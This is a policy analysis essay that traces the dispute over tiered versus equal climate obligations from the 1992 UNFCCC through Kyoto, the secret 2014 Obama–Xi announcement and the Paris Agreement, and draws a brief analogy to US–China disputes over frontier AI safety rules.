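# The 2014 US–China climate announcement and self-chosen national pledges as a model for AI safety

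## The dispute over equal and tiered obligations

In November 2014 the United States and China, the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, announced climate targets together. Each government had chosen its own target, and the targets were of different kinds. A year later the Paris Agreement made self-chosen national targets the rule for all its parties. Governments had argued for about two decades before that over whether rich and poor countries should have the same duties, and the dispute was one reason the United States stayed out of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. There is now a similar dispute about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which the same two countries compete for the lead.

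In both cases, the question is whether two rivals at different stages can accept rules on a shared danger when one rejects unequal obligations and the other rejects equal ones. An agreement can set obligations in three basic ways. Uniform obligations are the same for every party. Tiered obligations differ between named groups of countries, such as developed and developing ones. Under self-differentiation, each country chooses its own target, so obligations differ without anyone negotiating who belongs in which group.

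In *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*, Rajamani (2015) placed the ways a treaty can treat countries differently on a scale. At one end, the treaty sorts countries into categories and prescribes commitments for each. In the middle, countries choose commitments from a menu, and at the other end they define their own. She argued that more freedom makes it easier for a country to join but gives the other parties less assurance that its contribution matches its responsibility and means.

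### The 1992 convention and its lists

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) opened for signature at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and every later climate agreement in this report builds on it. Article 3 sets out the disputed principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" (CBDR-RC), under which all states share the duty to act but some must do more than others.

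The principle is based on responsibility and capability, which can imply different obligations for the same country. On responsibility, the preamble to the convention (United Nations, 1992) notes that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. Capability in practice means money and technology. A country can grow rich within a generation while its share of past emissions stays small, and the convention has no rule for weighing responsibility against capability.

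The negotiators used two lists to turn the principle into duties. Every party, including China, which was on neither list, had to compile an inventory of its emissions, draw up a national program to limit them and report to the other parties. Annex I listed 35 countries and the European Economic Community, covering the industrialized West, Japan, Turkey, Russia and much of Eastern Europe. Its members also had to adopt policies and report on them "with the aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The 24 countries on Annex II, together with the Community, had to help pay for developing countries' efforts.

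In *I Beg to Differ*, Biniaz (2017) judged that the distinctions between countries' commitments were relatively minor, except on finance. Susan Biniaz had been the US State Department's lead climate lawyer since 1989, so this is an American reading. The treaty's wording mostly supports her view on emissions, since the Annex I countries promised policies and an aim but no binding limit. But developing countries could point to another passage, which makes the extent of their action depend on the money and technology that developed countries provide and calls economic development and the end of poverty their "first and overriding priorities". Many of them argued that CBDR-RC required binding targets for rich countries alone.

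The lists were also hard to change. An amendment needed consensus or, failing that, a three-fourths majority, and the convention's provision for reviewing the lists required the approval of the country concerned. A country could volunteer for the Annex I duties at any time, but other countries had no practical way to move China onto the list against its will.

### Berlin, the Senate and Kyoto

In April 1995 the parties held their first conference in Berlin, where they found the Annex I commitments inadequate and agreed to negotiate stronger ones. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, called for numerical limits on the emissions of Annex I countries and ruled out new commitments for all others. Morrissey (1996), in *Global Climate Change*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, recorded the reaction in Washington. Members of Congress worried that the different treatment would put American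 industry at a disadvantage. Others noted that the parties had made no provision for moving developing countries into Annex I as their economies grew. State Department officials answered that the different treatment dated from 1992 and helped get developing countries to report their emissions. Timothy Wirth, the undersecretary responsible, hoped that those countries would later "graduate" to fuller duties.

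The Senate was not persuaded, and in July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, it voted on a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 votes in favor, none against and five senators not voting. The Byrd–Hagel resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so negotiators could tell from the vote what kind of treaty would fail.

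The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) names China among the countries that the Berlin Mandate exempted. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that sets new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also take on "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" their emissions within the same compliance period. The senators rejected a treaty that would set a deadline for the United States but not for China. They did not demand the same percentage cut from China, and a commitment to "limit" emissions could be met by slowing their growth.

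Countries adopted that treaty in Kyoto in December 1997. The Annex I countries agreed to cut their combined emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels for the period 2008 to 2012. Each had its own binding target, such as 7% for the United States, 8% for the European Community and 6% for Japan. Developing countries had no targets. Rajamani called this a stark form of differentiation in core obligations, without parallel in other environmental treaties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had given qualifying developing countries a grace period, but Kyoto set no date for their limits to begin.

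Biniaz writes that Kyoto sharpened the divide, and that this divide was a major reason the United States never joined. *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, an advocacy piece from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says more flatly that Kyoto failed in Washington because it violated Byrd–Hagel. Biniaz's wording is safer, because the Senate had also objected to the cost of the cuts themselves. After 1997, developing countries could cite the Berlin Mandate and the protocol built on it, while American negotiators could cite the Senate's 95–0 vote for Byrd–Hagel.

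### How binary the early regime was

*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), published in the journal *Environmental Politics*, challenges this common account of a rigid division between two groups. It traces several finer distinctions that negotiators made from the start. Former communist countries on Annex I could choose a different base year. The least developed countries could submit their first reports at their discretion. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if feasible" gave almost every government some room to argue its own case.

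The exceptions grew as individual countries argued for different treatment. Turkey was on both annexes because it belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, and it objected that it was too poor for either. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed taking it off both lists, but the European Union and Australia resisted. The parties did not settle the matter until 2001, when they agreed to remove Turkey from Annex II, keep it on Annex I and recognize its "special circumstances". Turkey ratified the convention in 2004. Iceland argued that a single smelter or factory could account for a very large share of a very small economy's emissions, and in 2001 it won permission to leave up to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of its Kyoto accounts.

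Kyoto's targets were also individual, ranging from an 8% cut for most of Western Europe to a permitted 10% increase for Iceland. If each rich country could have a target that suited it, it was hard to explain why Singapore and Botswana should both have none. The country lists had been odd from the beginning, since Turkey had a formal obligation to help Saudi Arabia financially even though Saudi Arabia's income per head in 1992 was about double Turkey's.

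The evidence is good, and it makes the Paris method look less like a sudden invention. It matters less for the dispute between Washington and Beijing, because most of the tailoring took place among Annex I countries or concerned small economies. The countries that joined Annex I after 1992 were Croatia, Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco, Slovenia and the successor states of Czechoslovakia. No large developing economy joined, and the division between Annex I and other countries mattered most for the largest of them.

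### A list that stood still

The Global Carbon Project estimates that in 1992 the United States emitted a little over 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, and China about half as much. China moved ahead around 2006, and by 2014 it was emitting close to 10 billion tonnes a year, compared with some 5.6 billion for the United States. In its 1997 resolution, the Senate expected the combined emissions of developing countries to pass those of the United States and the other OECD countries as early as 2015. A protocol that did not limit the largest emitter's emissions could not control the total, whatever the countries with limits did.

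Beijing could answer those figures by pointing out that China, with more than four times the population, still emitted far less per person in 2014 (roughly 7 tonnes against 17), and that the United States had been burning coal and oil on a large scale for much longer. There was therefore still a good argument for the 1992 division based on responsibility. There was very little argument for it based on current emissions, and the argument based on capability weakened every year that the Chinese economy grew.

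### From Copenhagen to Durban

Kyoto's first round of targets was due to end in 2012, and its members were losing interest in a second. Canada, Japan and Russia said they would stay out, while Australia and New Zealand did not commit either way. Two reasons were the absence of the United States and the rising emissions of China, India and Brazil. The European Union had accepted Kyoto's split between developed and developing countries as fair for a first round, but by now there was widespread pressure on the large developing countries to accept some kind of commitment.

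At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, China and India offered voluntary pledges. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out the Copenhagen Accord in the last hours. The full conference could not agree on it and only took note of it. Under the accord, Annex I countries would submit targets for 2020 and the others would submit "mitigation actions". The two groups also differed in who would check their results. Under the text published by the UNFCCC, developing countries measure and verify their own actions at home and report every two years, with international consultations under guidelines that protect national sovereignty.

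The Cancún conference a year later brought this model into the formal process. Both groups now defined their own pledges, although, as Rajamani pointed out, the types of pledge still differed between them. Developed countries pledged reductions across their whole economies, while developing countries could choose both the form and the level of their action. Much of self-differentiation was therefore in place before countries gave up the lists.

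In Durban in December 2011, the parties agreed to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would be "applicable to all". The decision did not mention CBDR-RC, which the Berlin Mandate had quoted in full. Rajamani attributes the omission largely to disagreement over what the principle meant. Some commentators, including Rajamani, took this as the end of different treatment for developing countries, and in 2013 she called it the "final blow". By 2015, however, she wrote that a subtler form of differentiation would be a defining feature of the new agreement.

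Her second judgment fits the phrase better, because an agreement can apply to every country and still set different obligations for each. The Durban decision ruled out another agreement like Kyoto, with targets for only one group of countries, but left open who would decide each country's obligations.

### The same dispute in AI

The two governments face a similar inequality in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies have generally held the lead, and Chinese developers are trying to close the gap. If both governments accepted the same ceiling on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, Beijing could see it as a way of freezing the American lead. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI,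 and it opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold others back. It also calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, so it does not reject safety rules as such.

If China instead had lighter duties until it caught up, Washington could see this as permission to catch up. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance in AI and treats denying advanced computing power to adversaries as a national security matter. The plan also provides for testing frontier models for security risks, which leaves room for some safety duties at home. A government with these aims would still struggle to defend a treaty that slowed its own companies more than China's. Neither document discusses tiers of safety duties, so the dispute is for now an inference from each government's stated aims.

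The climate arguments apply only partly to AI, and the differences strengthen both objections. A lighter climate target adds some tonnes to global emissions, whereas lighter safety duties could let a single developer cause a disaster. China also has less basis for claiming incapacity in AI than it had over emissions in 1992, because its developers work close to the frontier. On the other side, a country under an emissions limit can still grow rich by cleaner means, but a ceiling on AI training leaves it fewer alternatives. If the ceiling is below what its rival has already built, the country may have to stay behind for as long as the rule lasts.

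## The US–China announcement of November 2014

On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced in Beijing what their countries would do about climate change after 2020. Their governments had led opposing camps in the UN talks for about twenty years, and hardly anyone outside the two negotiating teams had known they were working on a joint text.

### Nine months of talks

The idea for a joint announcement came from the American side. Todd Stern, the US special envoy for climate change from 2009 to 2016, described its origin in a podcast interview, Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019). In January 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry called Stern to his office and asked what they should do next with China. The two governments had worked well together over the previous year, with a new working group on clean energy and an understanding on refrigerant gases. Someone on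 Stern's staff suggested that the presidents announce their targets for the Paris conference together in November, when Beijing would host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to appear alongside the United States, given its ties to the bloc of developing countries.

In February Stern telephoned Xie Zhenhua from Seoul. Xie was China's chief climate negotiator and a vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that draws up the country's five-year plans. He was interested. Kerry raised the idea with Xi in Beijing a few days later. According to John Podesta, the White House counselor who ran Obama's climate policy, the Chinese leaders also found it interesting but were not eager to pursue it. *The Secret Deal to Save the Planet*, published in Rolling Stone that December, is the fullest account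 of what followed the call, and it relies heavily on Stern and Podesta.

King, in *Stern discipline*, dates the secret talks from February 2013, a year too early. Stern puts the first approach in February 2014. Rolling Stone, which King quotes, places the telephone call just before Kerry visited Beijing. Kerry did not go there as secretary of state until April 2013, according to RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), a hostile review of Stern's memoir. Closer contact on climate did begin in 2013, which may explain the confusion.

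Obama wrote to Xi in mid-March about North Korea and the South China Sea, and pressed for a climate agreement in which both countries would make serious contributions after 2020. In July, Kerry, Podesta and Stern flew to Beijing for an annual high-level dialogue. Podesta and Stern spent a full day with their Chinese counterparts going over economic models and technologies to get a sense of what different levels of cuts would cost. Chinese officials then told them that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. The Americans wanted it earlier because that would give them more influence over the Paris negotiations. When the visit ended, Stern still did not know whether China would offer a cap on carbon, a cap on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

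Obama sent a second letter in early September, two pages long and mostly about the announcement. Xi did not attend the UN climate summit in New York later that month, and some outsiders took his absence as a bad sign. But Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli, who went in his place, asked to see Obama and told him that Xi had decided to go ahead. In an interview with the Chinese magazine Caixin, which appeared in English as Dialogue Earth's *Climate targets will drive sustainable development, says China's chief climate negotiator*, Xie said that Zhang had brought Obama the message that the two countries could make a joint statement. He said only that the matter had been in preparation for some time before that. A Chinese reader would have thought the proposal came from Beijing, although the Americans had been asking for seven months.

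The Chinese did not propose numbers until the last week of October, when they offered to stop the growth of their carbon dioxide emissions by about 2030. Podesta told Rolling Stone that the Americans wanted an earlier year but heard that the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had already approved 2030. The American team expected critics at home to call this a license to pollute for 16 years, so it asked China to also publish a previously internal goal of getting 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. The Chinese hesitated, and they wanted wording on the different obligations of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept. Podesta and Stern flew home without a deal.

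Obama left for Beijing before the two sides had settled the wording. The day before the summit, the Chinese agreed to publish the 20% goal and to say they would try to peak emissions early, and the Americans accepted a reference to differentiated responsibilities. Xie said the two teams finished the text on the day of the announcement. Nothing had leaked, and Rolling Stone's reporter, who had traveled with the American delegation in July, had heard no hint of a secret deal, even off the record.

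### What the text says

The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) states both countries' pledges in one short paragraph. The United States "intends" to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level in 2025. China "intends" to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to raise the non-fossil share of its primary energy to around 20% by 2030. Both also intend to increase their ambition over time.

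The word "intends" describes a plan and creates no duty. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *中美气候变化联合声明* (2014), uses *jihua*, the ordinary word for "plan", for both countries, so neither version binds one side more than the other. Neither government made its target conditional on the other's. In parallel action of this kind, two governments take steps for their own reasons and announce them together, and if one fails, the other has no claim against it.

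Each government also promised "best efforts" to go beyond the main target it expected to meet. The United States would try to cut emissions by 28% instead of 26%, and anyone could check by about 2027 whether it had succeeded. China would try to "peak early" but gave no year to check against, and even its main target was approximate, a peak "around 2030". Xie defended the word "around" two days after the announcement, in the AFP news agency's report *China climate negotiator defends flexible carbon target* (2014). He said that the state of the economy in 2030 was uncertain and that a responsible country sets targets it can be sure of meeting.

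The sentence that took the most bargaining commits the presidents to a Paris agreement that reflects "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in light of different national circumstances". The first half of the quoted phrase is the 1992 principle that the Durban decision had left out, and China had now regained it in a joint text with the American president. The second half was an addition that gave the Americans a new argument. If responsibilities depend on national circumstances, a country that was poor in 1992 can have greater responsibilities in 2030 without anyone having to amend a list. The announcement also does not mention the lists or divide countries into developed and developing.

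The Chinese text links the principle to national circumstances a little more loosely. Where the English has "in light of", it has *kaolü dao*, "taking into account", which makes national circumstances more a separate consideration than a guide to what the principle means. The difference is slight, but it allowed each government to interpret the wording in its own way. At a press conference published by the Chinese government (2014) on 25 November, Xie said that the new agreement must uphold common but differentiated responsibilities and that countries should act according to their national circumstances. He evidently took the addition as support for letting each country decide its own contribution, which the Americans also wanted.

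### Two targets without a common scale

The pledges differ in almost every respect that a comparison would need.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the target covers | Net emissions of all greenhouse gases | Carbon dioxide; separately, the energy mix |
| How it is expressed | A cut from the 2005 level | The year in which emissions stop rising; a share of primary energy |
| Target year | 2025 | Around 2030 |
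| "Best efforts" | 28% instead of 26% | An earlier peak, year not given |
| What it leaves open | Emissions after 2025 | The height of the peak and the rate of decline after it |

The most important omission from China's pledge was the level at which its emissions would peak. Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked at the time whether they would peak 10%, 15% or 25% above their current level. China was emitting close to 10 billion tonnes a year, so the lowest and highest of those figures differ by about 1.5 billion tonnes. Levi's *What the Big U.S.-China Climate Announcement Means* put the difference between the two ends of the American target, cuts of 26% and 28%, at some 120 million tonnes, so the uncertainty in China's pledge was about twelve times as large.

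Wang, He and Zhang (2016), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared the two pledges in *中美两国 2020 年后减排目标的比较*. They calculated how fast each country would have to lower its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. China's pledge required a reduction of about 4% a year, while the American pledge required 3.59% even with the full 28% cut, so China was doing more on this measure. They also found that China's emissions would peak at about 8 tonnes per person, at an earlier stage of development than US emissions had.

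Which country appears to do better depends on the measure, though. Emissions are output multiplied by intensity, so they rise as long as the economy grows faster than intensity falls. Xie gave China's growth rate as 7.5%. With intensity falling by 4% a year, emissions would still rise by about 3% a year until growth slowed to roughly 4%, when they would level off. An American economy growing at 2% with intensity falling by 3.59% would cut its emissions by more than 1.5% a year. A fast-growing economy therefore looks better when judged by intensity, while a mature one looks better when judged by absolute cuts. Stern made much the same point to Georgetown University, saying that a country growing at 9 or 10% a year cannot make net reductions without upheaval, but can reduce emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which can be just as hard.

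### What the figures required

According to the White House fact sheet issued with the announcement, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014), the new target would double the pace of American cuts, from an average of 1.2% a year between 2005 and 2020 to 2.3–2.8% a year between 2020 and 2025. These rates match the targets. Obama had already set a goal of 17% below the 2005 level by 2020, an average fall of about 1.2% a year. Getting from 83% of the 2005 level to 74% in the next five years takes cuts of 2.3% a year, and getting to 72% takes 2.8%. This assumes that the country meets the 2020 goal. If it fell short, it would have to cut emissions faster in the last five years.

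Levi thought the target would be very hard to meet without new laws. He estimated that if the United States tried to get the 26% from energy-related carbon dioxide alone, it would have to cut the use of coal in power plants by around 75% by 2025. The administration was therefore also counting on cuts in other gases, and on forests and soils to absorb more carbon. Levi also compared the target with the failed Waxman–Markey climate bill, which would have required a 30% cut by 2025 but allowed companies to meet a large part of it, perhaps more than half, by paying for reductions abroad. Without new legislation, Obama was promising larger cuts at home than the bill would have required.

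According to the fact sheet, China would have to add 800–1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030 to meet the 20% goal. That was more than the capacity of all its existing coal plants and close to the total generating capacity of the United States. Spread over 16 years, it is 50 to 62 gigawatts a year, or about one gigawatt (the size of a large nuclear reactor) every week. The comparison with coal somewhat overstates how much electricity the new capacity would produce, because a gigawatt of solar panels or wind turbines produces less over a year than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear plant.

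China's goal was for non-fossil sources to supply 20% of its primary energy, which includes the coal burned in steel mills and the oil burned in trucks. That is harder to meet than 20% of its power, which is how Rolling Stone described the goal. The difficulty also depends on how fast total energy use grows. If the non-fossil share doubles from 10% to 20% while energy use grows by half, the supply of non-fossil energy has to triple. In a commentary on Chinese energy policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2015) argued that a 20% share did not sound particularly ambitious, but that China could not reach it if its energy demand kept growing at its recent pace. Wang and colleagues calculated that non-fossil supply would have to grow by about 8% a year, a rate that doubles it every nine years.

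### What each government wanted at home

Obama needed the announcement to help defend his climate policy at home. Climate legislation had failed in the Senate in 2010, and Republicans had won the midterm elections a week before he flew to Beijing. His policy now depended on the Clean Power Plan, a set of rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed in June 2014 to cut emissions from power plants to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030. Ann Carlson and Alex Wang argued in Dialogue Earth's *US-China climate pledge can "shift domestic debate" in both countries* that the United States could not meet its target without these rules or something like them. They thought China's pledge would take away one of the opponents' main arguments, that American cuts would damage the economy while China went on polluting. They also thought it might even make the Supreme Court slightly less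 receptive to a legal challenge.

The rules had also helped in the negotiations, because American officials could point to them as proof that Obama was serious. But an EPA regulation is a weak basis for an eleven-year promise. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, had already said he would attack the rules, and Levi observed that Obama's successor would determine whether the country met the target. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Rolling Stone that it was not yet clear whether the climate agreement was America's or only Obama's.

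In China, the pressure came from air pollution. Rolling Stone cites a study that linked it to 1.2 million premature deaths in 2010. In May 2014, during the secret talks, Xie told the Financial Times that smog and climate change came partly from the same source and that smog had pushed China into bigger decisions (interview reposted by Koolearn, 2014). That source was largely coal, which supplied 68% of China's primary energy, according to Xie's interviewers in ChinaFile's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*, a second translation of the Caixin interview. A peak in carbon dioxide emissions and a larger non-fossil share of energy would both limit coal use.

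Xi also wanted to move the economy from heavy industry toward services and more advanced manufacturing, but state-owned coal, steel, power and oil companies were resisting. Carlson and Wang read the announcement as a signal to these companies from the top leadership, and Levi suggested that an international commitment would help Xi against opponents at home. Xie came close to confirming this in the Caixin interview. He said the leadership wanted targets that would promote structural reform, and quoted Xi as saying that China was cutting emissions for its own sake, not because others told it to. A Chinese official had good reason to say this whether or not American pressure had worked, but the smog and the coal companies' resistance were both real.

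The promise also had more legal backing in China than its wording suggests. Xie told reporters that the target was not yet legally binding because the National People's Congress would have to approve it in successive five-year plans. After approval, officials would divide the targets among provinces, cities and large polluters. He recalled that some places had switched off power supplies in 2009 and 2010 to meet earlier targets.

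Prestige also mattered. In *The Road to Paris 2015*, published in National Law Review, Covington lawyers compared coverage of the announcement in the two countries. The climate targets were the lead story or close to it in every large American newspaper they looked at. People's Daily led with the presidents' talks as a whole and their "new pattern of major power relations", and put the emissions targets on page 2. The lawyers concluded that the announcement mattered in China mainly as evidence of the country's standing beside the United States.

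Chinese climate experts likewise cared less about the figures than about the terms. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change*, a survey of Chinese commentary, reports that researchers at the National Centre for Climate Strategy, a government institute, regarded American acceptance of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities as a huge gain for China. They compared the announcement to setting a ship's course, since a ship can always speed up once it is heading in the right direction. This view suited China, whose own figure was loose. It also fits the last week of negotiations, when Chinese negotiators made concessions on publishing a number but held out for the principle.

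### Whether China had promised anything

American critics immediately attacked the asymmetry. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the deal "the most one-sided deal since Manhattan sold for $24 in 1626". A year later, a senator who opposed it said at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *2015 Paris International Climate Negotiations* (2015) that the announcement pointed to a Paris agreement that would be an economic and environmental loser for Americans. Some critics objected that China had to do nothing until 2030, and others that it had promised only what it would have done anyway.

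The first charge overlooks the work China had to do before its emissions peaked. Power plants take years to build and run for decades, so a country cannot let emissions grow freely until December 2029 and then halt the growth. The 20% goal also meant adding clean capacity every year from the start. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, mocked the idea that Chinese leaders would wake up on New Year's Eve in 2029 and build 1,000 gigawatts overnight. But the critics had a point about emissions, because China could let them rise for 16 years and the text set no ceiling on the peak.

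The second charge depends on what forecasters expected without the pledge, and most of them expected no peak by 2030. Levi's view is useful evidence because he was among the analysts who thought China's 2009 promise to cut its carbon intensity by 40–45% by 2020 went no further than business as usual. In 2014 he wrote that a peak by 2030 would require a significant departure from the path that most analysts expected. The US Energy Information Administration projected that China's energy emissions would still be growing by more than 120 million tonnes a year between 2025 and 2030. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua had modeled a peak in 2030, at 17% above the level at the time, but they had to assume a carbon tax of $38 a ton.

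Chinese estimates support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Xie told Caixin that several think tanks had put the peak in carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2035, or in 2040 if the government took no special measures, and that the central government had used all of these studies to choose 2030. Wang and colleagues found a peak around 2030 only in their scenario of strengthened low-carbon development. The pledged peak was therefore about ten years earlier than the one expected without special measures, and in the middle of the range Chinese experts thought possible.

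Some of the claims on the other side were inflated. Rolling Stone quotes the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert's estimate that the cap, if China held to it until 2060, would prevent 790 billion tons of emissions compared with business as usual. That is about 26 billion tons a year over the 30 years after 2030, more than two and a half times China's emissions in 2014. The estimate requires a baseline of almost unchecked growth, and Xie himself expected growth to slow.

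The critics had a stronger case if "anyway" included policies that Beijing had already decided on. The 20% goal existed before the Americans asked about it. Zhang had told the UN summit in September that China would try to reach its emissions peak as early as possible. The White House's own fact sheet said that the United States expected China to peak before 2030 because of its economic reforms and its plans against air pollution. In that case, the announcement put a date on a course that Chinese leaders had largely chosen. This was less valuable than a change of course but still useful, because a public date is harder to drop than an internal one.

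There was less argument about whether the two pledges together were enough to keep warming below 2°C. Hope (2014) explained the next day, in *A detailed look at the US and China's historic climate deal*, that they were not. Connie Hedegaard, the outgoing European climate commissioner, said that a Chinese peak in 2030 would come too late. ChinaFile's *Four Reasons Why the U.S.-China Climate Statement Matters*, a Chinese commentary that welcomed the announcement, still called the American target of a 26–28% cut "quite conservative", since American emissions had already passed their peak.

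### What the two sides bargained over

Each government chose its own numbers. Xie said that both sides had understood this from the start and that it had put them at ease. The English versions of his interview differ on this point. In ChinaFile's translation, the two countries had "worked together to help each other reach targets", which sounds more like joint planning. *Anticipating COP 21*, which draws on the Chinese original, reports him as saying that the targets were not subject to negotiation. This supports the first reading, and Podesta's story about 2030 also fits it.

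The American figure came from a long study of what existing law allowed and then, as Stern described it, a political debate about how far to go beyond that. None of the accounts mentions a Chinese request that changed the figure.

Either side could refuse to make a joint announcement. Stern said that both governments had to be comfortable with the other's target, because neither president would want to appear beside the other if the other's target was weak. This gave each side some influence over the other without any bargaining over percentages. The Americans used theirs to bring the announcement forward from 2015 to November 2014 and to get the 20% goal and the promise of an early peak into the text. They also obtained a sentence placing both targets within a longer move to low-carbon economies, which Podesta said was very important to Obama. China obtained the principle it wanted. As far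 as the accounts show, American pressure changed what China was willing to say in public and when, but not how much it planned to emit.

The pressure may have worked earlier and less visibly. Xie said China's target had to pass evaluation both at home and overseas, so the leadership presumably considered the American reaction when it settled on 2030. Eight months of letters, visits and shared modeling would have given it a good idea of what to expect. No one outside the Standing Committee can say whether the leadership would otherwise have picked 2035.

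The two governments did not address how much each was obliged to cut. Neither derived its target from a share of the cuts needed worldwide, and in the text they said only that they were "mindful" of the 2°C goal. Xie told reporters that the question could wait until all countries had submitted their targets, which could then be added up to make clear "which countries need to work harder".

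## How self-chosen targets became the rule in the Paris Agreement

The Paris conference adopted its agreement on 12 December 2015, thirteen months after the two presidents' announcement in Beijing. Under the agreement, every country writes its own climate plan and renews it every five years. Todd Stern, who had negotiated the announcement, thought it had done much to bring this about. Five days after the conference, in Brookings' *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015), he said that it had "electrified the climate world" and had been "tremendously influential" in getting other countries to produce their own targets. He was judging his own work, and governments had already agreed that countries would choose their own targets before he first raised the idea of the announcement with Xie Zhenhua.

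### Warsaw, November 2013

They did so at the annual UN climate conference in Warsaw. *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Warsaw* (2013), a summary by the American climate policy organization C2ES, reports that support had grown in the months before the conference for a hybrid in which each country would define its own commitment, with international rules for making the commitments transparent and tracking them. Governments still disagreed about whether developing countries' plans would have the same status as those of developed countries.

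In the end, the negotiators argued over the word "commitments". The draft decision invited all parties to prepare "intended nationally determined commitments", and China, India, Brazil and South Africa wanted to add a reference to Article 4 of the 1992 convention, which sets out the special duties of the Annex I countries. *Fight over developed-developing country differentiation in 2015 'agreement'*, Raman's report for the Third World Network (TWN), an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries, describes the closing session. China's delegate, Su Wei, said that commitments were for developed countries and that developing countries would enhance their actions. Stern replied that this belonged in the "Bali time warp", meaning the 2007 Bali Action Plan, which had treated the two groups separately.

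By then the session was almost two days late, and some delegates had worked for more than 30 hours without sleep. After a break of about an hour, India's ambassador returned with a compromise that replaced "commitments" with "contributions, without prejudice to the legal nature of the contributions". According to C2ES, the United States had originally introduced the word "contributions". It left open whether the plans would be binding, and it applied to rich and poor countries alike. The decision asked countries to submit their plans well before the Paris conference, and by March 2015 if they were ready. Bolivia and Cuba accepted the text but stated for the record that they would still interpret it in accordance with Article 4.

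When Stern telephoned Xie three months later, he was proposing that their two countries do early, and together, what the Warsaw decision asked of every country. The method of self-chosen targets predated the announcement. But the Warsaw conference had not settled the future of the 1992 principle, or whether China would present its plan as comparable to an American one. Su Wei's speech suggested that China might not.

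### From Beijing to Lima

The next conference opened in Lima on 1 December 2014, less than three weeks after the announcement. Its decision committed the parties to an agreement that reflects the 1992 principle "in light of different national circumstances" (UNFCCC, 2014). TWN (2014) pointed out that the United States had accepted the same wording in Beijing.

This is the best-documented effect of the bilateral deal, and the history of the phrase suggests that it mattered. The 2011 Durban decision left out the principle because developed countries wanted any mention of it tied to contemporary economic realities, which developing countries thought would amount to amending the convention. The next two conferences referred only to the convention's "principles" in general. Devex's *COP20 final text not good enough for Paris 2015* reported that developing countries at Lima still feared that changing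 the 1992 categories would be like rewriting the whole convention and would open it to more dangerous amendments.

The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating bloc that included China, told the conference's Peruvian president that the principle was their main concern. They got it back, but with a qualifier that gave developed countries much of what they had wanted in 2011. China had already accepted that qualifier in Beijing, which must have made it harder for the rest of the bloc to refuse it.

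The Paris Agreement uses the same wording, most importantly in Article 2.2, on how countries are to carry out the whole agreement. Most developing countries wanted the agreement "implemented on the basis of" the principle. Developed countries preferred to say that the agreement "reflects" it, which would have implied that Paris had settled what the principle meant. Under the final text, the agreement "will be implemented to reflect" the principle, so both sides can keep arguing about its meaning.

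The Lima conference did less to define the plans. *Self-Differentiation of Countries' Responsibilities* (Mbeva and Pauw, 2016) describes the disagreements. The United States and Canada wanted the plans to deal with emissions, while Brazil and the least developed countries did not want to limit them to emissions. South Africa wanted the UN climate secretariat to assess each plan before Paris, but China, India and Jordan opposed any advance review. The Lima decision listed information that a plan "may include, as appropriate", such as a base year and an explanation of why the country considered its plan fair and ambitious. The secretariat would report only on the combined effect of the plans it received by 1 October 2015.

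### The plans of 2015

By that date the secretariat had received 119 plans from 147 parties, covering 86% of global emissions. By the time the Paris conference adopted the agreement, the secretariat had 159 plans from 186 countries, compared with the 37 countries that had been set targets under Kyoto. There were fewer plans than countries because the European Union submitted a single plan for its 28 members.

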